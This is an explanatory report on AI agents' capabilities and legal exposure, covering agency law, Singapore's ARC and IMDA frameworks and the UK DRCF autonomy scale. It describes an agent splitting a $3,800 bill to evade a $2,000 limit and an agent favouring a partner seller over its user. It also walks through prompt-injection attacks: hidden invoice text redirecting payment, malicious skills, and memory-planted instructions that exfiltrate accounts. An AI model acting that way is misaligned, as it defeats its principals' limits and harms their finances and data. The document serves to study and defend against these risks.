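# AI agent capabilities and legal exposure: tool use, delegation, permissions gained at runtime, and spending

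## What AI agents can do, and the legal terms for who answers

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools, without a person approving each step. Most current agents run on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers add standing instructions, a memory and connections to other software, and the model chooses what to do next. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), reports no consensus on a definition, though agents usually plan, decide and act with some independence over multiple steps. Businesses already use agents for coding, customer service and office paperwork.

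The developer of an AI agent builds the agent or its model. The deployer uses the agent in its own business or offers it to customers. *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026) describes the deployer as the party that sets the permissions and policies, while a user interacts with the system but does not control its configuration. When an agent causes a loss, one of these parties or the victim has to bear it.

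Chatbots also cause losses, but only after a person reads their output and acts on it. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, argue that this step blunts the harm. An agent acts without it. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. If a chatbot had recommended the same eggs, the user could have decided not to buy them. Tang and Saadé point out that an agent's flawed plan may run to the end and have real effects before anyone detects the error.

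The contrast has exceptions on both sides. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount, and a Canadian tribunal later rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for the chatbot's statement. Some actions are also reversible. A bank can often undo a mistaken purchase through a chargeback, as Riedl and Desai note, but it cannot unsend an email or restore a deleted record.

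An imaginary office purchasing agent shows how much one system can do. A firm buys the agent from a software company and uses it to handle purchases. The agent reads staff requests by email, compares suppliers on their websites, asks a supplier's agent for quotes, requests access to the firm's ledger when needed, and pays invoices of up to $2,000. The firm is the deployer, and the software company is the developer.

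### Four capabilities

Tool use means acting on systems outside the model, such as websites, databases, email or code interpreters. The purchasing agent uses a tool whenever it opens its inbox or loads a supplier's page. IMDA distinguishes tools that only read data from tools that can change it. It also singles out "computer use" agents, which operate a browser by clicking and typing and so can do nearly anything a person at the same machine could. Tang and Saadé warn that low-risk tools can create a high risk when an agent chains them. For example, an agent that both reads email and pays invoices gives any stranger who has its address a path to the firm's money. Tool use also raises the legal question of whose access the agent is using: the firm's, an employee's, or some right of its own that a website's owner might refuse to recognise.

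Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. A fraudster might send the purchasing agent an invoice containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, to pay a different bank account. This can work because language models receive their instructions and the material they read as one stream of text, and they do not reliably tell the two apart. The attack is more dangerous against the purchasing agent than against a chatbot because the agent has access to money and can be tricked into making a payment, not just giving a bad answer.

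Delegation is giving tasks to other agents or accepting tasks from them. It overlaps with tool use, since a supervising agent can call a specialist agent much as it would call a search engine. But the specialist agent interprets the request and may pass part of it on again, which can make it unclear whose instructions an agent is carrying out. When the supplier's agent prepares a quote, it is answering the firm's request under the supplier's orders, which may include steering buyers to expensive stock. Under an old legal default, which Kolt (2026) explains in *Governing AI Agents*, a human agent generally may not appoint a subagent unless the agent reasonably believes that the principal consents, or an emergency leaves no time to ask. Software has no such default built in. AutoGPT, an early and rudimentary AI agent, could already create further agents to help with its tasks.

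An agent can also gain permissions or reach during a task that it did not have at the start, which is called runtime scope expansion. The purchasing agent, for example, has no access to the ledger until it asks and a clerk clicks "allow". This raises the question of whose permission that was, since the clerk may have had no power to open the ledger. The access may also outlast the purchase that prompted it. Tang and Saadé recommend that deployers treat authorisation as revocable and adjust it as they watch how the agent behaves.

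Financial execution is committing money or binding someone to a contract. Paying an invoice is both tool use and financial execution, and the second label raises the question of whose promise the agent has made. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts how Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had Claude run an office vending machine, where it repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost. A later version did better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Although the sums were small, the seller of the fish was entitled to know who had agreed to buy them.

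### What an agent can do, may do, and did

Suppose the purchasing agent pays with a company card that has a $10,000 limit. An employee asks for a workstation that costs $3,800. The agent asks the supplier to split the bill, then pays two invoices of $1,900 each.

People discussing such a case often confuse the agent's capability, permission, autonomy and conduct. The agent had the capability to spend $10,000, but permission only to pay invoices of up to $2,000. Its autonomy, meaning how far it decides for itself how to pursue a goal, was wide, because nobody had to approve its choice of supplier or its dealings over the bill. Its conduct was two payments of $1,900. Each payment complied with the wording of the rule, but together they very probably defeated its purpose. The firm's lawyer would talk about permission, and the supplier's lawyer about conduct. A regulator deciding in advance which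 agents need watching can assess only capability and autonomy, since the conduct has not happened yet.

The gap between power and permission is much older than software. Kolt quotes the fiduciary-law scholar Tamar Frankel, who observed that people who hold power on another's behalf can always use it for more purposes than they are allowed to. Software adds confusion over the word "permission", which engineers use for a setting on a credential, such as the card's limit, and lawyers use for what the principal has actually allowed. IMDA's scheme includes the engineers' kind of permission in an agent's "action-space", the set of actions it can take, and treats autonomy separately.

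The effect of the $2,000 ceiling depends on how it is imposed. If the bank enforces it, the ceiling reduces what the agent can do. If a manager must approve anything larger, it reduces the agent's autonomy. If it exists only as a sentence in the agent's instructions, it restricts only the agent's permission, and a prompt injection or a misreading can cause the agent to exceed it.

### Principals, authority and attribution

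The law of agency governs people who act for others. The person who acts is the agent, and the person or organisation they act for is the principal. Because agency and tort law differ from state to state, American lawyers usually start from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the common law that courts consult but are not bound by. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) starts there for the same reason. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, meaning one of loyalty. It arises when the principal assents to the agent acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents.

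Whether an agent's acts bind the principal depends on the agent's authority. An agent has actual authority when, at the moment of acting, the agent reasonably believes from the principal's words or conduct that the principal wants the act. This authority can be express or implied. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine a boss who hands an assistant an urgent document at 3 p.m. and says only that it must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the post office $75. Given the hurry and the lack of instructions, the assistant probably had implied authority to do so. Their earlier paper describes a similar errand, but with a $100 limit set by the principal. An agent who spends $150 on that errand exceeds the authority given and may have to pay the extra $50 personally.

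Apparent authority, which Commonwealth lawyers often call "ostensible authority", protects the outsider who deals with the agent. It exists when a third party reasonably believes that the agent has authority, and that belief traces back to something the principal said or did. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025), a set of teaching notes, explains that actual authority depends on the agent's reasonable belief and apparent authority on the third party's. The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court for the western United States, states that the alleged agent's own acts are never enough. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* describes a bar manager who tells a distributor that she may sign for new products. Her word alone would fail the Ninth Circuit's test, so the distributor's better argument is that the bar's owner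 made her the manager.

If the firm writes to its suppliers that "our purchasing agent handles all orders" and the agent then orders $6,000 of chairs, a supplier who never heard of the $2,000 ceiling would have a strong case for holding the firm to the order. The case would be weak if the only assurance came in an email that the agent itself wrote. Apparent authority is also easier to apply to software than actual authority, because it depends on what the firm did and what the supplier believed. Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believed, and Kolt calls the question of what an AI agent "believes" challenging and controversial.

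Attribution is the legal term for treating an agent's act as the act of a particular person or company. Authority is one basis for attribution, but courts have found others, as in *B2C2 v. Quoine*, a Singapore case about contracts made by trading software.

### Why an AI agent is not an agent in law

All of this describes human agents and companies. The word "agent" can mislead because it has a different meaning in computing, where an agent is "just something that acts", in the standard textbook's phrase. Desai and Riedl compare the two meanings. Legal agency rests on mutual consent, which software cannot give. It extends the principal's legal personality, while a software agent is a tool that extends the user's reach. Agency law also covers third parties, who need to know that a principal exists and who it is, whereas the standard model in computer science includes only the program and the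 person who sets its objective.

Human agents have a legal duty of loyalty that does not apply to software. Riedl and Desai describe a user who asks an AI agent to buy an item for under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys at $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn of the cheaper offer. A human agent who made this purchase would have broken the duty of loyalty.

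A comment in the Restatement, which Kolt quotes, states that a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent at common law, and that programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". This is because software is not a legal person, so it cannot own property, owe money or be sued. *Agentic AI Part II*, a briefing by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, concludes that an AI agent can neither pay damages nor appear in court. Somebody else would have to pay the overspent $50 in the courier example.

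Scholars dispute whether the rule should last. Kolt notes that the words "at present" leave room for change, and that the comment relies on a single article and omits writers who had argued the opposite. Kolt suggests that treating agency as a matter of degree could reconcile the opposing views, with a stronger case for applying agency law as programs become more autonomous. Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar whom Kolt also cites, objects that agency law would fail just when people needed it, because a principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority. The objection has force, since *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists the claim that the agent exceeded its limits among the arguments principals typically use to escape liability. That argument is harder for a firm to make when its software counts as its instrument.

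But calling software an instrument does not settle every case. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a hypothetical founder who staffs a company with AI agents, and it lists holding the founder vicariously liable as one of the difficulties. Vicarious liability is liability for another's wrong, as when an employer pays for an employee's careless driving. It ordinarily requires a wrongdoer, and a program that is not a legal person does not easily fit that role.

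### Negligence and strict liability

Claimants can instead argue that the people around the agent were negligent, meaning that they failed to take reasonable care and caused foreseeable harm. Under the Restatement, principals are liable for their own carelessness in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent, and Kolt suggests a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. *Acting with AI* (2026) identifies the facts that would matter in such a claim: control, authorisation, reliance, foreseeability, and how far the system departed from its assigned task.

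Foreseeability is the doubtful requirement, because Kolt questions whether it suits systems whose behaviour is so hard to predict. Whether a harm was foreseeable depends largely on how one describes it. Prompt injection is a well-known attack, so a firm that lets its agent pay new bank accounts based on an email could hardly claim that a fraudulent invoice was unforeseeable. It might more plausibly make that claim about the workstation billed in two halves.

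Strict liability makes a party pay damages without proof that it was careless. The most familiar form is product liability, where a manufacturer can owe damages for a defective product even if it took care in making it. Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to consider strict liability for AI agents, alongside agency law, contract terms and statutes. Claims would then tend to target the developer. This may not help a claimant much in the case of the purchasing agent, because the claimant would still have to prove a defect, and American product liability generally excludes purely financial losses.

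Whichever theory a claimant uses, several parties will have had some control. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that if liability simply followed control, operators could avoid it by failing to control their programs. Kolt would rather consider who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. On that approach, the software company could have built in a check on changed bank details and the firm could have had its bank enforce the $2,000 ceiling, but the employee who emailed a request for a workstation could have done neither.

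## Singapore: sorting agents by what they can do

Singapore's government has published two methods for assessing an AI agent before deployment. The Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework comes from GovTech, the agency that builds the government's digital services, and starts from a list of actions an agent can perform. IMDA's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, the national guidance for companies, considers both an agent's range of actions and its freedom to decide, and refers readers to ARC for technical controls.

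GovTech Singapore's Responsible AI team developed the Agentic Risk & Capability (ARC) Framework with feedback from the digital ministry and the Cyber Security Agency, according to the framework's 2025 website. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), published that December, gives a full account of the method, which is for an organisation's central team that must approve many agents and cannot study each one from scratch.

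### Why capabilities and not tools

In ARC, a capability is an action that an agent can carry out by itself with the tools and resources it has. Khoo and colleagues argue that governing agents tool by tool works poorly because tools do not match actions one to one. Google SERP, Serper, SerpAPI and Perplexity's search interface all let an agent search the web, so separate rules for each would repeat one another or conflict. GitHub, a code-hosting site, offers a single connector through which an agent can read other people's proposed changes or submit its own code. A rule strict enough for submitting code would be too strict for reading it. New connectors also appear so often that any list of approved tools would soon be out of date.

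Khoo and colleagues add that sorting agents by capability lets an organisation put heavier controls on riskier agents and lighter ones on the rest, and that people without technical training can follow the reasoning. A manager or an insurer can understand "it can make payments" but probably not the name of a software interface.

Khoo and colleagues find the rival methods harder to use. One proposal would track agents along continuous scales of decision authority, autonomy and accountability, but someone would have to measure those qualities and set the thresholds. Security specialists prefer threat modelling, which works out how an attacker could move through a system, but Khoo and colleagues consider it too complex for most developers. ARC is easier to apply, but its designers acknowledge that it has had no empirical evaluation, so whether it makes agents safer is unknown.

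### The purchasing agent under ARC

ARC lists thirteen agent capabilities in three groups. Cognitive capabilities concern how an agent plans and organises its work. Interaction capabilities concern how it deals with people and outside systems, and operational capabilities concern what it does inside a computing environment. The table applies them to the office purchasing agent.

| Group | Capability | What it covers | Does the purchasing agent have it? |
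|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Planning and Goal Management | Turning a broad instruction into steps and adjusting them | Yes: it turns a request into a purchase |
| Cognitive | Agent Delegation | Giving subtasks to other agents and coordinating them | Doubtful: it asks a supplier's agent for a quote |
| Cognitive | Tool Use | Choosing the best tool for a subtask | Yes: it chooses among email, websites and payment |
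| Interaction | Natural Language Communication | Conversing with human users | Yes: it deals with staff |
| Interaction | Multimodal Understanding and Generation | Handling images, audio or video | Only if it reads scanned invoices |
| Interaction | Official Communication | Sending messages that formally represent the organisation, without human oversight | Yes: it writes to suppliers |
| Interaction | Business Transactions | Exchanging money, services or commitments with outsiders | Yes: it orders and pays |
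| Interaction | Internet and Search Access | Finding information online | Yes: it compares suppliers |
| Interaction | Computer Use | Operating a screen by clicking and typing | Only if it pays or orders that way |
| Interaction | Other Programmatic Interfaces | Connecting directly to other software | Only if it pays or orders that way |
| Operational | Code Execution | Writing and running programs | No |
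| Operational | File and Data Management | Reading and changing files and databases | Yes: it opens invoices |
| Operational | System Management | Changing settings, computing resources and access controls | No: a clerk grants it access |

The agent has to pay through either a screen or a software connection, so a developer filling in the form could honestly report eight to eleven capabilities. The number depends partly on how the firm builds the agent and partly on how ARC defines the capabilities. ARC uses "Tool Use" to mean choosing between tools, which is narrower than the ordinary sense of acting on outside systems. Khoo and colleagues therefore do not assign it to a research agent whose only tool is web search. ARC spreads the ordinary sense across most of its interaction and operational groups.

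"Agent Delegation" fits the purchasing agent badly. The firm's agent can ask the supplier's agent for a quote, but it cannot direct how the supplier's agent prepares one. GovTech Singapore's *Capabilities*, an earlier list with fifteen entries, had a separate one for "Agent Communication", although it covered only agents within the same system. The December list dropped that entry, along with one for reasoning. It has no obvious place for contact with another party's agent, even though buyer and seller want different things and could end up in a dispute.

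### From a capability to a control

The firm uses the list of capabilities to identify which risks to consider. Khoo and colleagues describe each risk as a combination of an element of the system, a failure mode and a hazard. The element may be a component such as the language model or its memory, a design feature such as access controls, or a capability. The failure may come from the agent itself, from an outsider who manipulates it, or from a faulty tool. Four of the nine hazards concern security: harm to data, applications, networks, or identity and access. The other five are illegal activity, discriminatory content, inappropriate content, danger to users and misrepresentation.

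In ARC, the fraudulent invoice with hidden white text falls under the File and Data Management element, the external manipulation failure mode and, because the aim is fraud, the illegal activity hazard. An honest mistake is harder to classify. If the purchasing agent orders sixty chairs when the office needed six, nobody has breached its security or broken the law, and ARC has no hazard category for lost money or an unwanted contract. The draft risk register includes unauthorised transactions and mentions binding obligations among their consequences, so the omission is probably an oversight.

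That draft register has 46 risks. Eighteen arise from components or design and are the baseline for every agent, and the other 28 come with particular capabilities. The organisation scores each applicable risk from one to five for impact and for likelihood, then sets a minimum for each score. A risk that reaches both minimums is "relevant", and the organisation must adopt controls for it.

Khoo and colleagues work through two imaginary agents. A research agent faced 38 applicable risks. Its company set the minimums at 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which left ten risks and called for 17 controls. An agent that builds web apps for non-programmers faced 48 risks, and its more cautious company, with both minimums at 3, had to manage 25 of them. (Since the register has only 46 entries, the examples evidently rely on a different draft.)

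Because a risk has to pass both tests, one with the top score for impact and a likelihood of 2 would not be relevant for either company. Legal exposure often comes from such rare, severe events, though excluding them may be a sensible way to ration a team's attention. The scores could also hurt the company in court, because a claimant who has to prove that a harm was foreseeable could show that the company had rated the risk in its own register and set it aside.

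ARC sorts controls into three levels:

- **Level 0** controls are fundamental, and an organisation must adopt them as they stand.
- **Level 1** controls are standard, and an organisation should adopt or adapt them.
- **Level 2** controls are best practice for high-risk systems.

Suppose the purchasing firm sets the minimum scores for impact and likelihood at 3. It gives unauthorised payments a 3 for impact, because of the $2,000 ceiling, and a 4 for likelihood, because fraudsters often send false invoices. Both scores meet the minimums, so the risk is relevant. The register's Level 1 controls for transactions include asking the user to confirm each one, and having the agent only propose payments, which a separate program then executes. Confirming every payment would defeat much of the agent's purpose, but the firm may adapt that control to require confirmation only for new bank accounts.

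The separate program could also have stopped the split payment for the workstation if it had added up payments to the same supplier. The firm would have to think of that check itself, because the register describes unauthorised transactions as those outside approval thresholds, roles or authorisation limits, and each half of the bill was within the limit.

### A permission gained halfway through

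When the clerk clicks "allow" and gives the purchasing agent access to the ledger, the agent's ARC profile stays the same. The firm had already ticked File and Data Management because the agent reads invoices, and that entry also covers databases. The profile shows that the agent can read files and data, but not whose files and data it can read.

Khoo and colleagues give "altering agent permissions" as an example of a capability, but none of the thirteen capabilities they list has that name. The closest is System Management, which includes handling access controls. In the earlier version, GovTech Singapore's *Capability Risks* listed "Escalating the agent's own privileges" under System Management. The December register moved privilege escalation to the risks of system design, under roles and access controls, and lists only misconfiguration and overload under System Management.

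There is a good argument for the move, because gaining a permission changes what the agent's other actions can reach, so it differs in kind from searching the web or running code. Design risks are also part of the baseline, so a developer cannot avoid the question by leaving a box blank. But the register covers *unauthorised* escalation, through misconfiguration, exploitation or unintended behaviour, and the clerk opened the ledger on purpose. The firm might still catch the problem under another entry, overly permissive roles, if somebody reviewed the agent's permissions after the click, but a form the developer completed before launch would not help.

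### Action-space, autonomy and reversibility

Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, launched the national framework in Davos in January 2026. IMDA issued version 1.5 in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it in June.

IMDA assesses an agent's action-space and autonomy separately instead of using a fixed list of capabilities. An agent can have a lot of one and little of the other. In IMDA's illustration, one software engineering agent can freely search and read any file but cannot change anything or reach outside systems. Another can browse the web and modify files, but a person approves each step. ARC would list more capabilities for the second agent, but whether it is more dangerous than the first depends on how carefully the person checks each step.

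Autonomy depends partly on instructions. An agent that follows a detailed procedure has fewer decisions to make than one told to use its judgment. It also depends on human involvement, which IMDA divides into four degrees:

- **Agent proposes, human operates.** A person reviews and approves every action.
- **Agent and human collaborate.** The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as a payment, and the person can take over at any time.
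- **Agent operates, human approves.** The agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount.
- **Agent operates, human observes.** The agent needs no approval, though somebody may audit its actions afterwards.

The purchasing agent belongs to the third degree if a manager has to approve invoices above $2,000. If that limit is only written in the agent's instructions, the agent belongs to the fourth, even if the firm's managers believe otherwise. A British scale sorts agents mainly by autonomy, while IMDA treats autonomy as one of several factors. Autonomy affects the likelihood of an error, the range of an agent's actions affects the error's impact, and access to outside systems affects both, because the agent can leak data and attackers can send it instructions.

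Read access and write access differ in impact. An agent that can only read a database cannot damage it, although it can still disclose what it reads. If the agent can make changes, IMDA asks how easily someone could reverse them. Rescheduling a meeting is easy to reverse. Changes that trigger further obligations are harder to reverse, such as IMDA's examples of a contract and a sale. Financial transactions are therefore harder to reverse than a bank statement suggests. A chargeback may return the firm's money, but it does not by itself cancel the order, and the supplier can still sue for the price.

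IMDA includes a case study of Dayos, an automation company that sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and the feasibility of human review. Its agent resolves 60% of tickets without an engineer, including password resets and access requests. It needs an engineer's approval for another 30%, and it may not handle the remaining 10%, which include changes to permissions. Access requests and changes to permissions are hard to separate, since granting access usually involves changing permissions. Dayos treats the tickets its agent resolves alone as fully reversible, but an administrator who withdraws access cannot undo what someone read or copied in the meantime.

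IMDA deals with permissions more directly than ARC does. It recommends that an agent's authorisations be minimal, non-transferable and limited to a set time or session, with a defined route for requesting more. A person should not be able to give an agent more access than they have. IMDA concedes that this is difficult with existing technology, because authorisation systems typically use fixed scopes (named permissions set in advance), while an agent may need permissions that change with the task and the risk.

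IMDA prefers important limits to be built into the system rather than left to a prompt. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, does this for its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which records the agent may use and the largest total it may transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that the credential doesn't allow.

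Human approval is less dependable because people come to trust a system that has usually been right, and they tire of alerts. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals and how long they take, because few rejections and very quick decisions may mean nobody is really reviewing the proposals. If a firm later claimed in court that it had supervised its agent, the other side would want those figures.

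### OpenClaw

IMDA's *Case Study* (2026) applies the framework to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant released in November 2025. People give it instructions through chat services such as WhatsApp and Slack, and it can read files, send messages and run programs. By default it inherits the privileges of the user account that installs it, so it can open any file that the user can, including stored passwords and keys to other services. It may take instructions from anyone in a shared Slack channel, so an employee who connects it to one may unknowingly let every colleague there act with that employee's access.

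OpenClaw can also gain new functions after installation, so a list of its capabilities made on the day it was installed could be wrong within a week. Users download "skills", files of instructions and code for particular tasks, from public marketplaces that do little vetting. On 1 February 2026, the security company Koi found 341 malicious skills on one of these marketplaces, ClawHub. By 16 February it had found 824. Some skills that posed as video downloaders or cryptocurrency trackers contained software that steals data from Apple computers.

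IMDA advises against using the open-source version for financial transactions or sensitive data. For riskier actions such as payments, it wants the system to require a person's approval, because an agent can bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt. It recommends giving the agent its own accounts and withholding real passwords from it. The agent instead sends a placeholder, which a separate service replaces with the real credential. The agent should also have no control over the off switch or the logs.

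Another weakness is that OpenClaw stores its logs by default in a temporary folder that the computer clears whenever it restarts. A company that keeps this setting could lose the best record of who told the agent to do what, which a lawyer would ask for first after a disputed payment.

### Who is responsible, and what force the framework has

IMDA describes a supply chain of model developers, platform providers, tool providers, companies that build the agent system, deployers and end users. One organisation may fill several roles. Version 1.5 separated platform providers from system builders, which matters when a company builds an agent on another company's platform and sells it to a third party.

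Organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee those agents, remain accountable for what the agents do. IMDA tells deployers to set out obligations on security, performance and data protection in their supplier contracts. They should also ask for technical features such as narrowly scoped keys and records of each tool call. If a supplier cannot provide these, the deployer should consider another product or give the agent less to do. The drug company MSD, for instance, by default prevents agents in purchased software from acting in its other systems.

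The purchasing firm could therefore require its software supplier to add a check on changed bank details, and negotiate who pays if the check fails. Without such an agreement, the firm can't rely on IMDA's framework, which has no rule for dividing a loss between developer and deployer.

MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's announcement, describes the framework as guidance. The law firm Bird & Bird's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' actions. A company therefore commits no offence by ignoring the framework, but it cannot count on compliance as a defence. The framework is most likely to have an indirect legal effect in negligence claims, where published government guidance is natural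 evidence of what a reasonably careful company would have done. A deployer that ignored IMDA's advice on payments might find it hard to explain why. ARC is also voluntary guidance, but a court would probably give it less weight than the national framework because it is a technical method for governance teams.

### A record of what one deployment may do

ARC and IMDA's framework both help an organisation work out what an agent could do and how risky that is, but someone still has to decide what it may do in a particular job. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, proposes a document for this purpose, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP). The organisation completes one for each deployment, so the same agent would have different profiles in purchasing and in customer service.

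A profile has seven sections, from the agent's identity and working context to its monitoring and the signatures of the people responsible. The central section sorts actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. For the purchasing agent, comparing suppliers might be permitted, paying more than $2,000 conditional on a manager's approval, and changing a supplier's bank details prohibited. Every action with serious consequences needs a checkpoint and an approver. The agent has authority to make binding commitments only if the organisation expressly grants it.

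This is close to what lawyers call actual authority, and a signed profile would be good evidence of it. The profile would be less useful against a supplier who had never seen it and relied on apparent authority.

Under the profile's delegation rule, an agent called by another agent may do only what both are authorised to do, so authority cannot grow as work passes down the chain. If a purchasing agent with a $2,000 limit calls a payment agent with a $10,000 limit, the payment agent may spend only $2,000 on that task. The rule works inside one organisation, where somebody can compare the profiles. A World Economic Forum paper recognises that a buyer's agent and a seller's agent may operate under conflicting limits, but offers no general way to resolve the conflict.

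For permissions gained during a task, the ACAP is stricter than ARC. Any expansion of an agent's tools or authority requires fresh evidence and an updated record. The profile must also list each connection made through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to tools, with its scope and the conditions for revoking it. A purchasing agent that needs the ledger partway through a task cannot wait for a new evaluation, so the firm would have to foresee the need and enter ledger access as a conditional action with an approver. The clerk's click would then count as permission only if the clerk was that approver.

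An organisation with many agents will need a central list of such records. According to GovInsider's *Singapore gears up to scale public sector's use of AI agents*, GovTech is building a registry of who owns each government agent and what it does, as Singapore prepares to give agents to around 150,000 public officers.

### When capabilities combine

Khoo and colleagues write that systems with more capabilities are "inherently riskier". This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but an agent with fewer capabilities can still be riskier. A malicious website could trick an agent with only two capabilities, Internet Access and Business Transactions, into sending money to a thief. An agent that plans, converses, handles images, searches the web and chooses between search engines has five, but the worst it can do is probably give someone bad information.

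Under ARC, the organisation rates each capability's risks in context and does not use the number of capabilities as a score. An assessor who knows that the agent can pay invoices may therefore rate the impact of prompt injection higher. But the register lists risks one capability at a time, so the assessor has to notice the connection unaided. Khoo and colleagues call risks that arise from such connections "combinatorial risks" and class them as residual risks, meaning those that remain after the organisation has applied its controls. They advise adding further measures if the remaining risk is unacceptable, but give no procedure for finding the dangerous combinations.

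IMDA goes somewhat further. In version 1.5, it added system complexity to the factors that make harm more likely, reasoning that components can interact in unexpected ways. It also recommends taint tracing, in which engineers map how untrusted material could travel through a system. For the purchasing agent, they would follow a stranger's email from the inbox to the payment step and add a check along the way. This method finds risks that a list of capabilities misses. However, Khoo and colleagues consider it too complex for ordinary developers, so an organisation that chose ARC for its simplicity may still need a security specialist.

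Harmful combinations can also build up over time. In an example from IMDA, an attacker plants two harmless-looking instructions in OpenClaw's long-term memory on separate occasions. One is to gather all relevant data in one place when preparing a financial report, and the other is to export any such collection to an outside backup. Weeks later, the agent prepares a report and sends the company's accounts to the attacker. Restarting the agent would not help, because the instructions remain in its memory. The *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) recommends rebuilding a compromised agent from a version known to be safe and including its memory in the recovery.

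IMDA advises OpenClaw users to keep dangerous capabilities apart by running several agents with narrow roles instead of one with unrestricted access. The purchasing firm could have one agent read email and another make payments. The two would still have to communicate, and IMDA recommends fixed formats for such messages instead of free text, so that a stranger's instructions do not pass from one agent to the next. A form with fields for the supplier, the amount and the account number would keep out the hidden text in the fraudulent invoice, but the paying agent would still have to check the account number against the firm's own records, because the form could contain the fraudster's.

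## The United Kingdom: sorting agents by how freely they act

The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) has published a five-level scale that sorts AI agents mainly by autonomy. The scale appears in *The Future of Agentic AI*, a foresight paper released on 31 March 2026. Four regulators coordinate their digital work through the DRCF: the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the communications regulator Ofcom.

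The scale has no legal force. The DRCF warns readers not to take the paper as a sign of any member's current or future policy, so a company cannot gain an exemption by showing that its agent is at a low level. But some firms have asked for outcome-based rules tied to different levels of autonomy, according to MLex's April 2026 news report *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators*.

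### From tool to autonomous actor

The table gives the DRCF's five levels and imagines the office purchasing agent at each of them.

| Level | What the system does | What a person still does | The purchasing agent at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Responds to one request at a time, with no memory or outside actions | Makes each request and decides how to use the result | Summarises a quote that a clerk pastes in |
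| Assistant | Plans a few steps, uses approved tools and proposes what to do next | Carries out the proposal | Compares suppliers and drafts an order for a clerk to place |
| Operator | Completes a defined workflow and reports back | Authorises the workflow | Takes a staff request through to a paid invoice |
| Collaborator | Starts and coordinates work without constant prompts | Approves high-impact decisions | Notices that paper is running low and organises a purchase |
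| Autonomous actor | Makes decisions, manages resources and improves itself | Helps very little, but may keep a kill switch or a budget limit | Sets its own purchasing plans and refines its methods |

A tool becomes an assistant when it can plan and use other software, such as a search engine or a calendar. An assistant becomes an operator when the user authorises a whole workflow and the system carries it out. The DRCF's examples of operators include systems that submit expense claims or open and close help-desk tickets. An operator needs enough memory to track its progress, and it must handle routine exceptions. A collaborator also begins work on its own initiative, and an autonomous actor controls resources and can change itself.

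The step from assistant to operator probably matters most for legal exposure. Users of chatbots and assistants can still decide not to act on what the system proposes, but an operator's user gives permission once, at the start, and may learn of a mistake only from the report at the end.

The DRCF describes the scale as one of "autonomy and sophistication", but the two do not always rise together. It says a system needs more initiative, memory, tool use and coordination to move up. Initiative is a matter of autonomy, but the other three are closer to capability. A crude program that pays every invoice on arrival, without anyone's approval, fits neither of two categories on the scale. It can't be a tool, because tools take no outside actions, and with no plan or memory it is far too simple to be a collaborator. Such systems are a difficulty for the scale because the DRCF's definition of an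 agent includes algorithms other than language models.

### Placing the purchasing agent and real products

The purchasing agent is an operator. It handles each request from its arrival in the inbox to payment of the invoice, within a workflow the firm has authorised in advance. It has one feature of a collaborator if a manager must approve payments above $2,000, but it still waits for a member of staff to ask for something.

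The firm could turn the same software into an assistant by having a clerk place every order. The level therefore describes a deployment rather than a product, so a developer with a hundred customers could not accurately state one level for all of them. Singapore's four degrees of human involvement also describe deployments.

An agent's level doesn't change when it gains access partway through a task. When the clerk clicks "allow" and opens the ledger, the agent can reach more of the firm's data, but it has no more freedom to make decisions. The split bill for the workstation is harder to judge, because the DRCF expects operators to handle routine exceptions, and an agent might treat a spending limit as a routine exception.

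The DRCF reports that most practical deployments are assistants or operators, giving examples but no count. Customer-support systems that sort tickets before passing them to employees are assistants, while systems that process expense claims are operators. In March 2026 the DRCF regarded collaborators and autonomous actors as still largely theoretical. That judgement may not last long, since Loosemore (2026) observed in *Latest Agentic Score* that by November large technology companies had launched personal agents in the UK, or were about to, citing Meta's Muse as an example. Even if the judgement still held, a scale that puts most of the market into two neighbouring levels would not separate products very finely.

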